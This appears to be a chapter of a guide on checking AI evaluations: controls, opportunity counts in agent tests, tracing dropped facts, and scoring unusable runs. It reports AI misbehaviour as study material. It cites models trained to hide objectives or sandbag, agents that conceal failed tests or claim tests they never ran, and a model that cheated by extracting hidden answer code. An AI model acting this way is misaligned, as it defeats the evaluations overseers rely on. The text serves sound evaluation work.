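### Remove the content

The evaluator can also replace the scenarios with irrelevant text and see whether the answers change. For example, each server scenario could be replaced with a paragraph about a bakery's opening hours. If the model still says "no" every time, the scenarios aren't determining its answers. The question itself might still be determining them, since a model could object to copying itself under any circumstances. A second version should therefore blank out the question too: "Would you ____? Answer yes or no." Jeong and colleagues used many such content-free prompts to estimate which positions a model prefers.

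On a multiple-choice test, hiding the question and keeping the options is often more informative. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) did this with 400 legal questions, placing the correct answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice doesn't depend on the content of the options, its accuracy with the correct answer in a given position equals the rate at which it picks that position. The four accuracies must then add up to 1, however strongly the model favors one position. For Amazon's Nova Pro they added up to 1.085, an average of 27.1%, which is not clearly different from the 25% expected by chance.

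A sum well above 1 would mean that the options reveal some of the answers. Shuffling them can't fix this, because the model can recognise the correct option in any position. Such a sum doesn't prove that the model used a superficial shortcut, though. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) examined the reasoning of 12 models that were given only the options. Some of their correct answers came from recalling facts or ruling out false statements, which a good student might also do.

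### Ask for free text and extract the answer afterwards

The most expensive test removes the answer format. The model explains what it would do in its own words, and a second model records the decision. Huang tried this on 21 of the 23 configurations. The models rarely avoided committing themselves, and two judge models from different developers both found a clear decision in 97.5% of 23,035 replies. The judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies they both scored and never recorded opposite decisions. The results also had a median correlation of 0.87 with separate ratings of each action on a numerical scale, so the yes/no format probably caused most of the inconsistency.

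If the free-text verdicts match the one-word answers, the format isn't the problem. If they differ, the model may be answering by reflex, or it may have lost accuracy because it had to reason and follow a format at once. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured this loss by asking ten models for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX and comparing the results with free text. Qwen3-8B lost an average of 6.6 percentage points across tests of science, mathematics and logic, and 8.7 when software also forced its output to follow the format.

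Most of the accuracy loss in the six open models came from the prompt's format instruction. Lee and colleagues found a significant effect in 39 combinations of model, task and format, and in 36 of them the instruction alone was enough to produce it. The models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely and then converted the answer to the required format in a second step. Three of the four closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average from the instruction. Another of the three, GPT-5.4-nano, still fell by 59.4 points on mathematics when software forced its output into XML.

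The scorer can cause part of an apparent loss. On the mathematics problems, ordinary extraction kept missing correct answers inside the markup, so Lee and colleagues used an LLM judge, which reduced the measured loss.

Free text helps with both problems, so an improvement doesn't show which one the evaluator had, but the earlier counts usually do. A reflex pushes the mistakes towards one answer, and balanced accuracy approaches 50% on a yes/no test. Lost reasoning tends to spread the mistakes over several answers, and the replies still partly follow the answer key.

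### When a constant answer is correct

A model may answer "no" to all 200 server scenarios because it would never copy itself. In that case, it should answer "yes" when asked whether it would refuse, choose the refusal option whether it is labeled A or B, and decline in free-text responses. If it does all three, the constant "no" is a valid result.

Many real dispositions lead to mostly one answer but allow exceptions, which new items can reveal. For example, the evaluator could add scenarios in which the developer asks the model to copy itself as a routine backup. If the model says "yes" to these and "no" to the others, it is responding to the content, even if 95% of its answers are the same. If it refuses the backup too, it may be very cautious rather than giving a fixed answer, so the evaluator also needs to ask the reversed question.

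A model that always gives the same answer also gets every item right if that answer is correct for all of them, as it can be in a test made up only of harmful requests. Balanced accuracy is undefined on such a test because it averages the accuracy on harmful requests and the accuracy on harmless ones, so the evaluator needs to add harmless requests to calculate it.

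## Check that the model engaged with the task in agent and behaviour tests

An agent may avoid a forbidden action only because it never got far enough to take it. A 0% rate of deception, sabotage or rule-breaking should therefore be calculated only from runs in which the model received the relevant information, had working tools and reached a point where it could have misbehaved.

### Count the runs in which the behaviour was possible

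Take an invented test of whether a coding agent lies about its results. The agent has to run a set of tests on a program and report what happened, and one of the tests always fails. A lie would be a report that hides the failure. The scorer finds no lies in 100 runs, but most of the runs ended early:

| Stage | Runs that got this far |
|---|---|
| Started | 100 |
| Had a working command for running the tests | 64 |
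| Ran the tests and saw the failure | 31 |
| Wrote a report before the step limit | 12 |

The agent could have hidden the failure in only 12 runs. Solving (1 − p)^12 = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 22% on its rate of lying, whereas counting all 100 runs would have given 3%. (The rule of three is too rough for a sample this small and would give 25%.)

The 3% is a valid upper limit on how often the agent lies in this set-up, with its broken command and tight step limit. But anyone who deploys the agent will presumably repair the command. If 90% of runs then ended in a report, the same data would be compatible with lies in up to 20% of all runs. At the current rate, the evaluator would need more than 800 runs to get 100 with an opportunity to lie, so it is more efficient to repair the command first.

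It is best to define what counts as an opportunity before the test, then check the record of commands and files to see whether one occurred. The agent's own summary is poor evidence, since an agent can claim to have run tests that it never ran. Such false claims belong in a separate count from cases where the agent hid a failure it saw.

The model can also influence whether it reaches the opportunity. If an agent stops early whenever it suspects a test, the denominator includes only the runs in which it didn't suspect one, and those may not be typical. Publishing the whole table, with the reasons runs dropped out at each stage, lets readers judge how much this matters.

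### What to extract from the transcripts

Seven kinds of evidence help to show whether a model engaged with a task. None is enough alone:

| Evidence | What to extract | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt as received | The exact input to the model, searched for the fact on which the behaviour depends | A later call may have lost the fact |
| Successful tool calls | The number of calls to each tool, and the errors | A model can send a refusal through a tool |
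| Task-specific facts | Names or figures that the model could only have found in the task | The model may copy a name without using it |
| Steps taken | The number of messages and actions | A long run may be a loop |
| Reason for stopping | A finished task, a limit, an error or a refusal | An agent that gives up may declare the task finished |
| Refusals | Open refusals, warnings from the model's host, and runs in which the model stops trying | The wording varies between models |
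| Remarks that this is a test | Any mention of an evaluation or a benchmark | A model may suspect a test without mentioning it |

Long transcripts and many tool calls don't prove engagement. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One model, labelled B4, produced transcripts of about 800 messages in roughly 30% of its attempts. In those transcripts, 95% of its messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually submitted these refusals through the answer tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. A count of steps or tool calls would have made B4 look unusually active, even though it hadn't engaged with the exercises in at least those attempts.

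Three other models made a first attempt at some tasks and then gave up. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress, and made no more tool calls. Their median message was nearly 1,000 characters long, compared with 100 or fewer for the other models, and the long messages tended to appear where the tool calls stopped. This pattern is a useful clue, and an evaluator can look for it without using another model.

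The Institute also searched for fixed phrases and asked a language model to label messages. The two methods disagreed about B5, the newest model from one developer. The search found the phrase "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" in 10% of B5's transcripts and a warning about the developer's usage policy in 31%, while the labelling model found almost no refusals. The labelling model covered only a subset of the tasks and treated each message separately, which may explain the difference. The Institute hadn't checked its labels against human labels, and a labelling model needs the same tests as any other LLM judge.

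Phrase searches have the opposite weakness, because they can miss refusals. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, METR (which measures what AI agents can do) and several other organisations, give an example in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*. When scores on a set of hacking tasks came out unexpectedly low, they searched the logs for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". They found a few refusals, but when they read the logs, they discovered that the search had missed clear ones because different generations of models refused in different words.

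Dubois and colleagues suggest manually reading transcripts that contain tool errors or came close to a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. The evaluator can cover more transcripts by reading only the start and end of some. When every run scores zero, the evaluator can instead choose a few transcripts from each stage of the table of opportunities.

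In their worked example, Dubois and colleagues removed empty and incomplete runs before the analysis. That is reasonable for a study of how models refuse, but an evaluator who reports a rate should first count those runs and record why they ended. Otherwise, the results would not show a fault that stopped half the runs.

Text the model receives can reveal that it is being tested. Dubois and colleagues mention AgentHarm, a test of whether agents carry out harmful requests, in which error messages showed the model a file path containing the word "benchmark". Tool outputs are therefore worth searching as well as the model's own remarks. A model that recognises a test may still engage fully with the task, but its behaviour is weaker evidence of what it would do outside a test.

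### Trace the facts through delegated calls

Some agents pass parts of a task to further calls of the model, and a fact can get lost on the way. In the experiments on safety benchmarks, Gringras found this in the procedure that lowered the scores most. One call splits a question into sub-questions, up to three worker calls each answer one, and a last call combines the answers. Gringras recorded the input to every call in 150 runs with three models and searched it for signs of answer options, such as a letter in brackets:

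| Call | Inputs with signs of answer options |
|---|---|
| Splits the question | 75 of 150 |
| First worker | 0 of 150 |
| Second worker | 3 of 148 |
| Third worker | 5 of 125 |
| Combines the answers | 75 of 150 |

The options appeared in 0% to 4% of the workers' inputs. These percentages are somewhat too low because half of the questions showed no signs of having options. For questions with options, the true shares could be as high as 4% for the second worker and 10% for the third. An evaluator who read only the first and last calls would have found the options in both and concluded that nothing was missing.

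Gringras then added the options to every worker's prompt and compared the results on 200 questions for each of five models. Claude Opus 4.6 had given 189 safe answers when asked directly and 157 through the splitting procedure. With the options restored, it gave 186, recovering 91% of the loss. The recovery was 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, 63% for Mistral Large 2 and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama 4 Maverick gave 158 safe answers when asked directly and 143 through the splitting procedure, with or without the options. The missing options therefore plausibly caused much of the drop in the other four models, but they may not be the whole cause, since the new prompt also told the workers to take the options into account.

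The same tracing works for tests of sabotage or rule-breaking. For example, a main agent might receive the rule "Don't email customers" and pass the job to a second agent without it. If the second agent then emails a customer, it hasn't knowingly broken the rule. Similarly, if a test of self-preservation tells only the main agent about its planned replacement, the second agent's good behaviour is no evidence about self-preservation. The evaluator can attach an unusual name or number to the important fact and search for that marker in the input to every model call. Finding it shows that the fact reached the model in that call, though the model may still have ignored it.

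### Check which verdicts the test allows

The design of a test can also push a model towards a verdict even when the model receives everything it needs. Bronder (2026) studied this in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, using a text adventure in which the model GLM-5.2 searches a set of sites for a target. Each search uses part of a budget. The model can stop at any time by declaring the quest complete or unreachable, and software with access to the answer scores the declaration. Completing the quest ends the game automatically, so a declaration of completion is always false.

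Bronder kept the model fixed and found four ways in which the set-up seemed to change its apparent honesty. In the table, a "definite verdict" means that the model declared the quest complete or unreachable:

| Change in the set-up | Result without it | Result with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Incomplete" added as a third verdict | 38 of 40 games ended in a definite verdict | 7 of 40 | The two sets of games ran at different times |
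| A sentence explaining how to complete the quest | 18 of 59 games ended in a false verdict | 0 of 58 | Far fewer games reached a verdict |
| Remaining budget shown as a dimming lantern instead of a number | 38% of games ended in a definite verdict | 15% | Bronder noticed the pattern afterwards |
| A distinctive voice for the narrator | 15% of games ended in a definite verdict | 31% | Bronder noticed the pattern afterwards, and the prompt also gained an extra block of text |

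When the third verdict, "incomplete", became available, the model used it in 28 of the 40 games. With only two verdicts, a model that is still uncertain has to guess or keep searching until its budget runs out, and the evaluator may record a guess as dishonesty. But "incomplete" was also the safest choice because it could never be marked wrong, so the drop in definite verdicts doesn't show that the model had become better at judging its own knowledge.

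As in the coding example, the denominator for the second row should include only the games in which the model gave a verdict. According to the added sentence, the quest ends only when the player names the target site with its token, and declaring it complete does nothing. After reading this, the model spent more of its budget testing candidates and stopped to give a verdict in 10 of 58 games, down from 43 of 59. False verdicts fell from 18 of 43 to 0 of 10. With only 10 games, the true rate could still be as high as 26%, but using all 58 would make the limit appear to be 5%.

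The improvement is probably still real. If the sentence had no effect on the verdicts and the games were independent, there would be about a 0.9% chance that all 18 false verdicts came from games without the sentence. The games weren't fully independent, though, because the model played the same six quests repeatedly.

A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, translated the player model's sentences into moves, and some of the verdicts it recorded weren't the player's own. When the player wrote "But I do not halt yet", Haiku recorded that the player had stopped and declared the quest complete. In one series of 256 verdicts, 11 didn't clearly come from the player, and ten of those were false declarations of completion. An evaluator who finds an apparent case of deception should therefore compare the recorded action with what the player wrote.

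Repeating the same game often changed the verdict too. On three of four quests, the most common outcome occurred in fewer than eight of ten runs. Bronder recommends running each configuration at least ten times and reporting the whole distribution of outcomes.

These results come from one player model, one narrator model and one invented world, and Bronder doesn't expect the effect sizes to carry over. Claude Fable 5 also carried out the analyses and wrote much of the paper under Bronder's supervision, though the logs are public and anyone can recompute the tables. The study is good evidence that a test's design can produce or remove apparent dishonesty, but it doesn't estimate how often this happens elsewhere.

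### Pair each impossible problem with a solvable twin

A test of whether a model objects to flawed requests needs sound requests too. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem*, paired each valid mechanics problem with a version that differed in one detail, which made it physically impossible. The flawed version might, for example, ask about a disk spinning faster than its burst speed. They checked every answer with two independent methods of calculation.

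The models had to end each reply with "solved" or "cannot solve". Yang and Wang counted a reply as a rejection if it ended with "cannot solve" or left out a required answer. In the main set of 30 pairs, gpt-oss-120b rejected 10 of the flawed problems but also 14 of the valid ones. The reason given each time was that the calculation was too hard to do by hand, so these were refusals to do the calculation rather than objections to a flaw. The other 13 models rejected flawed problems 279 times, and 275 of those rejections named the planted flaw.

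The valid twin also helps interpret cases where a model accepts a flawed problem. A model that can't solve the valid problem may not understand it well enough to notice a flaw. Yang and Wang therefore repeated some comparisons using only pairs whose valid twin both models had solved. This left 17 pairs for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus 5 rejected 13 flawed problems that Opus 4.8 accepted, and Opus 4.8 rejected one that Opus 5 accepted.

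Yang and Wang counted a call that hit the time limit or used up its tokens as a failure, not a rejection. Had they treated every missing answer as withheld, a slow model would have looked careful. But counting missing replies as failures can distort the comparison when one model times out more often than another. In a repeat of the experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rejected the problem and Sonnet 5 didn't on nine of ten flawed problems, and the reverse never happened. However, three of Sonnet 5's calls had ended without a reply. On the seven problems where both models replied, the split was 6 to 0, which was no longer statistically significant. Reporting rejections, other replies and missing replies separately lets readers make both comparisons.

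The choice of status labels mattered here, as it did in Bronder's game. In the first round, three recent models failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. In 11 of those replies, the model stated the flaw, solved a corrected version and still reported "solved". Yang and Wang later replaced the label "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, compared with 12 under the old format in the same period. Opus 4.8 also rejected all 30, up from 9. However, the number of valid twins it solved fell from 24 to 19, which a test with only flawed problems would have missed.

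Results from a small number of repeats can mislead. Opus 5 scored 12 here, but in three runs with the same prompts a day or two earlier, it had rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the 30. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether the model behind the service had changed or whether its results vary that much.

Twins also work for tests of misconduct. In the coding example, one twin could contain no failing test, so that an honest report says everything passed. If the scorer flags that report, it is responding to the wording rather than to a lie. Another twin could openly ask the agent for a sample report that marks the failed test as passed. If the agent can't produce that file, the zero in the original test may only mean that the report tool doesn't work.

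### Run a model trained to misbehave

The most complete positive control is a model known to show the behaviour. The evaluator trains a copy of the model under test to show it, or finds an existing model that does, and runs the same evaluation on that model. A second copy, given the same amount of harmless training, is a better negative control than the original model because it shows the effect of the extra training alone. The original can't serve as the negative control because the evaluator doesn't yet know whether it misbehaves.

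Suppose the evaluator trains a copy of the coding agent to hide failed tests. In 40 of 100 runs, the copy sees a test fail and then writes a report. Comparing the reports with the test logs shows that 36 of them hide the failure, and the scorer flags 27 of those 36, so its sensitivity to this kind of lie is 75%. For the original agent, 0 flagged lies in 12 opportunities is therefore consistent with a true rate as high as about 29% (22% divided by 0.75). The evaluator shouldn't replace those 12 opportunities with the trained copy's 40, because training may have changed how often the agent finishes the task.

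A simpler version skips the training and instructs a model in its prompt to misbehave. This can show that the tools, the logs and the scorer work together. It is less useful for checking whether the test would expose a model that hides its behaviour without such instructions.

Two studies from 2025 show how much detection can depend on the investigators' access to the model and on the behaviour they are looking for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated raters used in training, including by exploiting the raters' errors, and to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing this aim, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model questions and could not see its training data or internal activations. Many outside evaluators have the same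 limited access.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, by Taylor and colleagues, tested whether sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, can be detected. One team prepared five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team couldn't reliably tell those from the honest ones. Tests that used only the models' replies failed when a model imitated a weaker one convincingly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging.

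The usual objection to such controls is that trained behaviour may be easier to detect than behaviour that arises naturally. Training examples tend to resemble one another, so the model may misbehave often and in the same words. The people who write the examples may also share assumptions with the people who write the test. A natural tendency could be rarer and take forms that nobody thought of. However, the sandbagging study shows that trained behaviour can also be very hard to detect, so these controls could make a test look either better or worse than it is. Nobody can measure this bias directly without natural cases to compare.

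A failed control is therefore more informative than a passed one. If the evaluation doesn't flag a model that demonstrably lies in most of its reports, a zero for another model is very weak evidence that it is honest. If the evaluation does flag the lying model, this shows only that it can detect lies of that kind and frequency. Several control models give better evidence, especially if different people train them and some misbehave only rarely. Even with five control models, a high miss rate is still possible, because an evaluation that would miss 45% of such models has a 5% chance of flagging all five.

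## Find the fault when a check fails, and decide what to do with the scores

A failed control shows that something is wrong but not where. The pattern in the replies usually narrows the search:

| Symptom | Likely causes | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| All outputs are empty | Failed requests, a stop string that ends every reply at once, or a faulty prompt | Read the stop reason and any error message, then resend one item without the stop string |
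| All outputs end at the same length | A token limit | Double the limit for ten items |
| One letter throughout | The extractor picks up a letter from repeated text, the item's content is missing, or the model has a format reflex | Compare the raw outputs with the extracted letters, then reorder the options |
| The score equals one letter's share of the key | The model always picks that letter, or the scorer enters it for unreadable replies | Count the answers, with unreadable replies in their own row |
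| The score is well below chance | Unreadable replies count as wrong, or the key is shifted by one | Calculate the accuracy on readable replies alone, then tabulate the answers against the key |
| The score is perfect | The average leaves out unreadable replies, the prompt contains the answer, or the scorer fails open | Check the denominator, search the prompts for the reference answers, and score some wrong answers |

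The same symptom can come from different parts of the pipeline. In the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues, Qwen3.6 returned empty outputs on one benchmark because of a stop string. Foundation-Sec returned 490 empty outputs out of 500 on another benchmark because the prompt contained a literal placeholder, which removing the stop string would not have fixed.

The extractor may also be the reason a model's recorded answers are all the same letter. Some of Primus-Merged's replies on SECURE began by repeating the list of options, so the extractor recorded the "A" at the top of the list. When a score is perfect, the quickest thing to check is how many answers it was calculated from. Gemma-4, for example, scored 100% on only two readable answers.

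When a model's score matches that of a constant answer, the match can be partly a coincidence, and only a count of the answers to each type of question shows whether it is. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, ran automated searches for better prompts for Qwen3-14B, using multiple-choice questions about people's age and survival. The model's score rose from 20.3% to 54.0% in one search and 54.5% in another, but a constant answer would have scored 53.9%. On the survival questions the model had become nearly constant, answering "Yes" at least 94.6% of the time. However, it did better than a constant answer when asked which of two people was older, and worse when asked to place a person in an age band.

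A failed check can also be a false alarm. Xu and Chen ran their own checks on seven pipelines that had no planted fault. One check, which compared the make-up of each sample with that of the whole benchmark, raised an alarm on all seven. It is worth running a new check on a working pipeline first to see how often it raises a false alarm.

### Compare four records for the same ten items

If the symptom doesn't settle the cause, the evaluator can save four records for each of ten items: the exact prompt after the chat template, the raw output, the extracted answer and the score. The ten should include controls that failed, controls that passed and a few real items. The raw output is the best place to start because it lies in the middle of the pipeline:

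1. If the raw output contains the correct answer, the fault comes later. A wrong extracted answer points to the extractor, and a correct one with a wrong score points to the scorer or the key.
2. If the raw output is wrong or empty, read the prompt and try to answer it. If a person can't, the fault is in the stored item or the template.
3. If a person can answer the prompt, send it again with a higher token limit and no stop string. A correct reply points to the settings. A wrong one leaves the chat template, the model's host and the model itself.
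4. If all ten scores are right, the fault may affect only some items, or it may be in the average. Recalculate the average by hand, then take another ten items from those with the oddest results.

You can also tell from the records whether the model has to run again. Berriche and colleagues distinguish re-scoring, which applies a new extraction or scoring rule to stored outputs, from re-generation, which produces new outputs after a change to the prompt or settings. Re-scoring takes little compute, and it isolates the effect of the new rule because nothing else changes. On RedSage-Bench, the same stored replies from Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when the whole reply had to match the key and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match. Re-scoring could not recover answers from the replies to the prompt with the placeholder, because the models had never given any.

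It is best to change one thing at a time when re-generating answers. The settings should also be kept with the four records, since two runs with identical prompts can still differ. The CyberMetric benchmark's paper specified random sampling, but its released code set no sampling values, and in the audit the code picked the most probable token each time. Switching to the paper's settings raised Primus-Merged's score from 17.2% to 57.2%.

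Small differences in wording don't necessarily mean anything is wrong. When Xu and Chen ran one model on two kinds of graphics processor, the text differed in about 58% of calls, but no accuracy changed by more than one percentage point.

An agent's run can have hundreds of steps, so the search for a fault has to cover the steps as well as the parts of the harness. *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents* (2026) automates this search with four LLM agents. They turn the log into a series of linked steps, trace the failure to a step and to the part of the harness responsible for it, write a repair limited to that part, and check that the repair reduces the fault without causing unacceptable damage elsewhere.

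### From zero flags to a repaired result

In a hypothetical evaluation, an LLM judge reads 200 replies from a customer-service model that has no authority to promise refunds. The judge says whether each one promises a refund, answering "Yes" or "No". The evaluator has mixed in 20 controls, ten with a promise and ten without, and set the pass mark at 18 correct. The judge answers "No" for all 200 replies and gets 10 of the 20 controls right.

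Guessing would also get about 10 controls right, so the evaluator counts the answers. All 220 are "No", which is correct for the ten controls without a promise and wrong for the ten with one. The remaining explanations are a judge that always answers "No", a parser that always records "No", or a judge that never received the replies.

The evaluator saves the four records for five missed controls, two passed controls and three real items. One of the missed controls looks like this:

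| Record | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Does the passage promise a refund? Answer Yes or No. Passage:" and then nothing | The same words, followed by "I'll put the £40 back on your card today." |
| Raw output | No | Yes |
| Extracted answer | No | Yes |
| Score | 0 | 1 |

The raw output was already wrong, so the parser didn't cause the error. All ten prompts end after "Passage:". Someone had renamed a field in the data file from "reply" to "response", so the template inserted an empty string where the passage should have been. The same kind of fault removed the answer options from the BBQ prompts.

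Before changing the code, the evaluator pastes the passage into one saved prompt and resends it. The judge now answers "Yes", which supports the diagnosis. The evaluator corrects the field name, adds a line that stops the run if any field is empty, and reruns all 220 items. The judge gets 19 of the 20 controls right and flags 14 of the 200 replies (7%, with a 95% interval of about 4–11%).

By the rule of three, the original result of 0 out of 200 would have suggested a rate of at most 1.5%. The entire new interval is above that.

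The judge found nine of the ten control promises and wrongly flagged none of the ten harmless passages. The one it missed was a refund promise in unusual words ("You won't be out of pocket"). With only ten harmless passages, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 26%, and a rate of 7% would be enough to produce all 14 flags. The controls passed, so the judge can now detect a promise, but they don't show how many of the flags are real. A person should therefore read the 14 flagged replies before anyone treats 7% as the rate of promises.

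If the evaluator had kept rewording the question until the judge passed, the 20 controls would no longer be a fair test of the judge, and the evaluator would need a new set.

### Why a second run can repeat the fault

Evaluators often check a surprising result by rerunning the evaluation on new items. The project that led to Xu and Chen's study shows how this can fail. An automated search had tried to improve the harness around a small model trained on the biology of ageing, starting from a limit of 64 tokens for the model's reasoning and answer together. The improvement it found was to call the model again with reasoning switched off whenever the first call had used nearly all its tokens. The gain in readable answers recurred on a second set of questions.

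Later audits found that the original setting had produced no readable answers to 556 new questions. Switching reasoning off did about as well as the improved harness, with 47% as many tokens. The harness had also been sending the model the reference answer to each question, formatted as one of the model's own earlier replies. The second run couldn't expose this because it used the same code. The auditors found it by comparing the number of tokens the server received with the number in the intended prompt, which differed by the length of the reference answer.

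Xu and Chen then planted six faults from this project in a harness, one at a time, and ran it with up to four models. For each combination of fault and model, they predicted that a second set of questions would reproduce the distortion. The prediction held if the fault moved the result by more than 5 percentage points in the same direction on both sets, and the two shifts differed by less than 5 points. The whole of each confidence interval had to meet these conditions.

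| Planted fault | Shift on the first set, in points | Shift on the second set | Held | Failed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreadable answers scored as "A" | +20.8 to +28.9 | +22.3 to +29.2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| A fallback rule replaced part of the answer key | −14.5 to +0.1 | −14.8 to +0.7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| A token limit of 64 in the starting setting | +12.4 to +63.8 | +12.5 to +63.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
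| The reference answer sent to the model | −5.2 to +43.0 | −3.0 to +40.4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Questions divided unevenly between the sets | −0.1 to +7.2 | +0.4 to +10.1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| The wrong output layer loaded | +0.5 | +1.4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The token limit affected the reported gain over the starting setting, while the other faults affected the score itself. Overall, the prediction held in 9 of 20 cases, failed in 4 and was inconclusive in 7. Xu and Chen couldn't test one more case because it needed unreadable answers for the scorer to turn into "A", and the model gave none.

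The scorer that turned unreadable answers into "A" shows why the distortion returned. It gave false credit for every unreadable reply to a question whose correct answer was A. With SmolLM3-3B, such questions made up 20.8% of the first set and 22.3% of the second, so the false credit was nearly the same for both sets.

Seven of the nine successful predictions follow almost directly from how Xu and Chen built the faults, so they illustrate this mechanism more than they test it. The two more informative cases involve the fallback key, which differed from the benchmark's own key on about half of the survival questions. It lowered one model's score by 14.5 points on the first set and 14.8 on the second.

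In all four failed predictions, the fault had moved the score by less than 2 points, so there was little to reproduce, and the failures don't mean that the second run exposed the fault. Some inconclusive cases look more like successes. For example, sending Qwen3-14B the reference answers raised its score by 43.0 points and then by 40.4, but the sets were too small to show that the two shifts were within 5 points of each other.

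The token limit also shows how much work can be wasted on repairing the wrong part. Two of the automated searches for Qwen3-14B began with the 64-token limit and could change only the prompt. Each search produced 975 new prompts, all of which scored zero.

### Unusable runs

Some runs will still be unusable after the repairs, because a request timed out, a reply had no readable answer or an agent broke the rules of the task. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, 30 runs are unusable, and it succeeds in 42 of the other 70:

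| Treatment | Result | What it measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count unusable runs as failures | 42% | How often the model succeeds in this set-up | A fault in the harness looks like a lack of ability |
| Leave them out | 60% | How often it succeeds when the run works | The remaining tasks may be easier |
| Report both, with the number of unusable runs | 42% and 60%, 30 unusable | Both | Readers may quote whichever figure they prefer |

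If the model would have succeeded in all 30, its score would be 72%, so the true score could be anywhere from 42% to 72%. The third treatment is usually best because it shows readers this range. If one figure has to come first, the evaluator can choose it based on why the results are missing. Berriche and colleagues counted a model's empty or unreadable reply as wrong, but their rule was to leave out any question on which the judge itself failed. That division is sensible, but a reply cut off by a token limit doesn't fit clearly into either group, because the cutoff depends on both the evaluator's limit and the length of the model's reasoning. It is better to rerun such items with a higher limit than to debate how to count them.

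How unreadable replies are scored can change which of two models comes first, because the models rarely produce them at the same rate. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on MMLU-Pro, a pattern-matching parser failed to find an answer in 47.4% of the replies from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, but in only 2.5% of those from a Falcon 3 model of the same size. Counting unreadable replies as wrong would cap the Llama model's score at 52.6%, however good its answers were.

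It can also reverse the result of an experiment. Xu and Chen gave SmolLM3-3B 527 school mathematics problems, once with reasoning on and 512 tokens, and once with reasoning off and 1,500 tokens. They divided the difference in accuracy into three parts:

total change = newly readable + readable both times + no longer readable

If unreadable answers count as wrong, switching reasoning off raised accuracy by about 11 points, which is the relevant result for someone who wants to use the model with a 512-token limit. That net change combines a gain of 19.7 points from problems whose answers became readable, a loss of 3.6 from problems with readable answers both times, and a loss of 5.3 from problems whose answers became unreadable. On the 340 problems with readable answers both times, switching reasoning off lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points, which is better evidence about whether reasoning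 helps the model with mathematics.

METR (2026) faced a similar choice with agent runs when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with such runs:

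| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's standard rule | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest. The standard rule treats the model as unable to solve those tasks honestly, while counting the runs as successes treats it as able to solve them all. Excluding the runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on scores OpenAI had shared with it when it judged that the model was not far ahead of others.

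The standard rule still has the advantage that METR had it before seeing this model's results. An evaluator who chooses a rule after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the result they want.

### Debug welcome results as well

Looking for faults only in unwelcome results can bias an evaluation even if every repair is correct. Suppose ten models each have a true score of 60%. Faults lower three of the scores to 50% and raise another three to 70%. Without repairs, the average is still 60%. If the evaluator repairs only the three low scores, the average rises to 63%, because the remaining faults all raise scores.

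Faults in an evaluation also distort comparisons between models. When Berriche and colleagues applied the same corrected pipeline to ten models, nine moved by at least three places on at least one benchmark. Gemma-4 rose by three to seven places on all eight benchmarks, while Llama-3.3 fell on seven. If Gemma's developer had repaired only its own model's runs, Gemma's corrected scores would have been compared with other models' scores that still contained faults.

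Four rules reduce this bias:

1. Before the run, write down the controls, the pass marks and the treatment of unusable runs.
2. Apply them to every model and every result. Read the records for ten randomly chosen items even when the score is what everyone hoped for.
3. After a repair, repeat all the checks and then the whole evaluation, including the models and items that seemed fine. For a fault in extraction or scoring, re-scoring all the stored outputs is enough.
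4. Stop when the checks pass, whatever the score is by then. Keep the earlier results and the reason for each change.

A full rerun can be expensive, which is partly why Hugging Face removed DROP from its ranking. If a rerun is too expensive, the evaluator can withdraw the affected scores, but shouldn't compare repaired scores with unrepaired ones.

A repair may also involve choosing between two defensible rules, such as matching the whole reply or only its beginning. It is safer to choose by testing both on reference answers and known wrong answers, without looking at how each affects the model's score.

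Automated repair tools usually start from failures, because their purpose is to make an agent better. *Trace-to-Architecture* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that investigates every task on which an agent lost points. In one example, the harness stored advice that the agent needed, but a setting kept it out of the prompt. Changing the setting helped with the target task but harmed related ones, so the tool rejected the change. The tool writes its conditions for accepting a repair before testing it. The target tasks must improve, selected tasks that already worked must keep working, and the logs must show that the agent used the changed part.

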